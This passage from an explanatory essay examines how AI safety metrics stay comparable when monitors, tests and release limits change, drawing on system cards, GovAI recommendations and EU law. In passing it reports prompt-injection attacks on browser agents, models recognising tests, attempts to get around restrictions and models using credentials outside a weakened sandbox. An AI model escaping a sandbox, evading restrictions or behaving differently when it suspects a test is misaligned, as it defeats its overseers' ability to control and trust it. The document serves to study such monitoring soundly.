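| 5,000 | 3 / 4 | +0.020 | −0.067 to +0.107 | No | No | No |
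| 100,000 | 60 / 75 | +0.015 | −0.004 to +0.034 | No | Yes | No |
| 1,000,000 | 600 / 750 | +0.015 | +0.009 to +0.021 | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two rows show no significant difference, but only the second shows that the update is harmless for the release decision. In the third row, the difference is certainly real but too small to matter for that decision. None of the three overlaps would justify using the series to track small improvements.

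Showing that the two versions are equivalent takes a lot of data. If they had exactly the same flag rate and disagreed as often as in the table, the company would need about 58,000 double-scored sessions for a 90% chance of passing at the wider margin. The company also has to set the margin before seeing the results, because anyone who has seen the second row could choose a margin of 0.035 and pass.

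### Restating the release limit

The company's actual replacement is far outside either margin. The new agent fails the 0.6% limit under the new monitor, with 0.758% flagged, and passes under the old one, with 0.439%. This isn't a conflict about the agent. The limit was set for the old monitor, and the company has to restate it before applying it to the new one's flags:

new limit = (1 − new specificity) + (old limit − (1 − old specificity)) × new J / old J

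Here J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The result is 0.4% + 0.4% × 0.896 / 0.598, or 1.0%, so the new agent passes.

The company can reach this verdict without knowing the error rates precisely. In the overlap, the new monitor's flag rate was 0.32 to 0.35 percentage points higher than the old one's, or 1.70 to 1.73 times as high. Adding the difference to the old limit gives a new limit of 0.92% to 0.95%, and multiplying by the ratio gives 1.02% to 1.04%. The new agent's rate of 0.758% is well below all of these. A rate of 0.98% would have been over the limit by the first method but under it by the second, and the company would have needed human labels to decide.

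Leaving the limit at 0.6% would have changed the policy greatly. A flag rate of 0.6% corresponds to a true rate of 0.67% under the old monitor and 0.22% under the new one, so the same limit would have become three times as strict. The company may well want a stricter limit once it learns how much misconduct the old one allowed, but it should decide this openly. The limit is clearest when written as a true rate, with the equivalent flag rate for each monitor beside it.

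Limits expressed in words need the same care. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a reworded threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered AI systems that could "significantly help" threat actors cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording covers systems that can substitute for scarce human experts, with damage comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19. The change from helping to substituting for experts seems to make the threshold harder to cross, while the lower level of damage seems to make it easier.

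Anthropic regards the rewording as a clarification and believes its arguments that past models had not crossed the threshold still hold. That may be right, but it concerns only models judged to be below the threshold under both wordings. A model close to the threshold could cross it under one wording but not the other, so it would be useful to apply both to the next few models.

A threshold without a number is hard to restate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that Anthropic's newest model has not crossed one such threshold, but asks what result would have counted as crossing it. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the submitted work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Without a stated limit, readers can't tell how close 15 days is to the threshold.

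### Frozen or improved instruments

The best argument for freezing an instrument is that it makes differences between agents much easier to attribute to the agents themselves. Freezing also prevents a developer from switching to whichever instrument gives the better result.

The best argument for improving a test is that agents and attackers change. In Anthropic's earlier test of prompt injection in web browsers, where instructions hidden on a page are meant to take control of the agent, the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 was near zero. Anthropic then had professional testers devise new attacks in 129 environments that were more complex. Without additional safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against the same model when it used extended thinking. A company that kept only the old test would have continued to report almost no vulnerability.

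Anthropic connected the old and new results by running older models on the new test. Under the same conditions, 40.0% of attack attempts succeeded against Opus 4.7. But the testers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, so the choice of attacks may explain part of the newer model's advantage, as Anthropic partly acknowledges.

A frozen test can also fail just when a decision depends on it. A variant of Claude Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated. Threats also change, so Anthropic updated its tests of tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5.

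Sometimes it is best to end the series and report why, which is more informative than publishing another low score. In the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explains that it stopped reporting full results for scenarios involving blackmail and murder because the model often stated that it was in a test, and Anthropic no longer trusted the scenarios to represent real behaviour.

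Keeping both instruments is often affordable. If the coding-agent company ran the old monitor on all 100,000 sessions a month, it would pay to score each session twice and have about 140 flags to review beyond the new monitor's 758. Some of these additional flags could be real cases that the new monitor missed. Running the old monitor on a random tenth of sessions would be much cheaper, but it would produce only about 44 flags a month, too few to detect a monthly change much smaller than 40%. The cheapest option is to store the transcripts and a working copy of the old monitor, and run it only when someone disputes a trend.

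Companies should use the improved monitor to catch misconduct and to decide on releases, with the release limit restated for the new monitor, because missing a new kind of misconduct is worse than breaking the series. The frozen monitor is useful for checking the trend as long as it still detects what agents do. Companies should decide in advance which monitor to use for each decision, or they will be tempted to choose the more convenient number. They also can't keep linking new monitors to old ones forever, because each conversion adds error. If each has an independent standard error of 5%, four in a row have a combined standard error of about 10%.

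### Comparability in recent system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) makes its category changes easy to find by explaining the merged and renamed categories in a note below the results. All four models in the table have a score in the merged category, "hate", and OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant using a paired test, which requires both models to answer the same prompts. The comparison within the card is therefore sound. Publishing GPT-5.3 Instant's scores on the two former tests beside its merged score would have linked the new results to those in earlier cards.

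Another reason not to copy an older model's score from its own card is that OpenAI tests the latest versions of its earlier models, so their scores may differ from those it published at launch.

The interpretation of the scores is weaker. OpenAI calls the new model "comparable" to its predecessor wherever the difference is not statistically significant.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant, safe replies | GPT-5.5 Instant, safe replies | Change (points) | Significant? |
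| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gore | 86.7% | 70.3% | −16.4 | Yes |
| Hate | 90.4% | 82.7% | −7.7 | No |
| Extremism | 100.0% | 94.3% | −5.7 | No |
| Sexual content | 85.7% | 80.6% | −5.1 | Yes |

The score for hate fell more than the score for sexual content, yet only hate counts as comparable. Unsafe replies to the hate prompts rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. The prompts are deliberately difficult, so these are not rates in ordinary use. The rise could be due to chance, but OpenAI has shown only that it can't be sure the model became worse, not that the model stayed about the same.

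OpenAI also reports no meaningful difference on a test of gender bias because the confidence intervals overlap, although the measured bias rose by 40%, from 0.0072 to 0.0101. Overlapping intervals are even weaker evidence of no difference than a non-significant test result. If two independent estimates have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals overlap until the estimates differ by 3.9 standard errors, while an ordinary test would detect a difference at 2.8.

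OpenAI's handling of HealthBench, a test of health advice, is a good example to follow. Longer answers tend to score higher, so OpenAI introduced a correction for length. It recalculated the scores of three earlier models and published both versions of the scores, so readers can see how much each comparison depends on the correction. The correction reduced GPT-5.5 Instant's lead over GPT-5.3 Instant from 3.0 points to 1.8. It also moved GPT-5.5 Instant from slightly below GPT-5.2 Instant to slightly above it.

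For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used the same version of its automated behavioural audit as for Claude Mythos Preview, apart from 23 added scenarios. The audit has about 1,300 scenarios and scores behaviour out of 10, so the additions could shift an average by at most about 0.18 points. Readers can use that figure as a margin when comparing the two system cards.

Two investigator models conducted the audit conversations, and Anthropic checked whether the choice of investigator affected the results. It never turned a significant advantage for one tested model into a significant advantage for another. This rules out the worst kind of disagreement, but an improvement that is significant under one investigator could still be insignificant under the other.

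The evidence from internal monitoring is harder to compare. Anthropic says it monitors "most internal traffic", which is too vague to correct for coverage. It found the worst examples from Opus 4.8 less concerning than those from Mythos Preview, but cautions that staff had used Opus 4.8 less before its release. The worst example observed partly reflects how much people used the model, because an incident that occurs on average once in 100,000 sessions has a 63% chance of appearing in 100,000 sessions but only a 10% chance in 10,000.

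Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 attempted to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and calls this comparable to Mythos 5. An upper bound is not much use for tracking a trend, because the rate could rise from one in a million to 50 in a million without changing the published figure.

The audit has since grown from 2,600 sessions for each model in the Opus 4.8 card to about 4,100 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic, *Transparency Hub*, 2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best audit scores to date, but it also reports that the company broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. The record is meaningful if Anthropic ran the earlier models on the same scenarios, but not if it took their scores from older cards.

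The newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic compared five models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is at most about three scenarios in a thousand and could easily be chance, but the improvement on Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be chance.

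However, both new models expressed suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If Mythos 5.2 were as inclined to leave the sandbox as Mythos 5.1, its suspicion would have had to stop it in about 85% of the cases where it would otherwise have left.

Fable 5.2 also shows how much a new instrument can change a metric. In early testing, its safety classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's. If the safeguards are as robust as before, as Anthropic says, most of the blocks that disappeared were probably false alarms. Anyone who used blocked requests as a proxy for attempted misuse would wrongly conclude that it had fallen by more than half. A company can also make a classifier stricter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a "temporarily wider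 safety margin" against attempts to bypass the safeguards.

Correcting only some of the old figures in a series can make them harder to compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists a correction to results on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. A better detector found nine more unintended solutions, and Anthropic marked them as wrong, which lowered the best single-agent score from 74.72% to 74.01%. Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent configuration, so that one has passed a stricter check than the others. Anthropic disclosed this, so readers can allow for it.

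### What GovAI wants companies to disclose

GovAI makes five recommendations for companies that monitor their internal agents:

1. Report the share of model outputs that the company monitors, separately for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer.
3. Report the share of those that the reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
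5. Make the synthetic attacks similar to real ones.

Multiplying the first three figures gives the share of attacks that a company acts on. If it monitors 95% of outputs, its filters pass 45% of the attacks in them to reviewers, and the reviewers escalate 80% of those, it will act on about 34% of attacks. This assumes that attacks are as common and as easy to detect in the unmonitored outputs as in the monitored ones.

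Whenever a monitor changes, publishing these figures for both versions, tested on the same attacks, would show readers how large a rise in escalated cases to expect from the new version alone. But the list omits false alarms. When misbehaviour is rare, readers also need the share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags, or at least the share of flags that reviewers reject.

### What the law requires

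Laws that require monitoring of AI systems give little guidance on changes of monitoring method. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The deadline is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

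According to a July 2026 report in the National Law Review, amendments to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 55 has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents since August 2025.

None of these articles requires an overlap or a marked break when a provider changes its monitor. The deadlines also depend on when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so a regulator who counts reports will, like any other reader, have to ask how the provider detects incidents.

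The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations, in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, to document their test sets, metrics and tools, and to reassess regularly whether the metrics are still appropriate. These steps would record changes but not measure their effect.

The gap is widespread. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, examined 21 governance frameworks and found that most lack guidance on rigorous reporting. They also scored how thoroughly 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 described their context, and the average was 0.86 on a scale where 1 means minimal information and 2 means comprehensive. These scores predate the system cards above and measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests.

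They propose that each report state when its results will become obsolete, for example after substantial fine-tuning, and whether the evaluator will repeat the test. This would help when the monitoring instrument changes, because evaluators could list a new judge, prompt or threshold among the conditions that make results obsolete.

### What to demand beside a trend line

- The raw counts behind every point, with the definition of a case and the unit of the denominator.
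- The date of every change to the instrument, with a gap in the line wherever the operator could not bridge it.
- The old and new readings on the same sessions, with a confidence interval for the difference.
- The equivalence margin, and evidence that the operator set it before seeing the results.
- Coverage for each type of use, and the monitor's error rates on the current agent.
- The versions of the older models, and whether the evaluator ran them again or copied their scores.
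- Any limit on the chart, restated for the instrument that produced the latest point.
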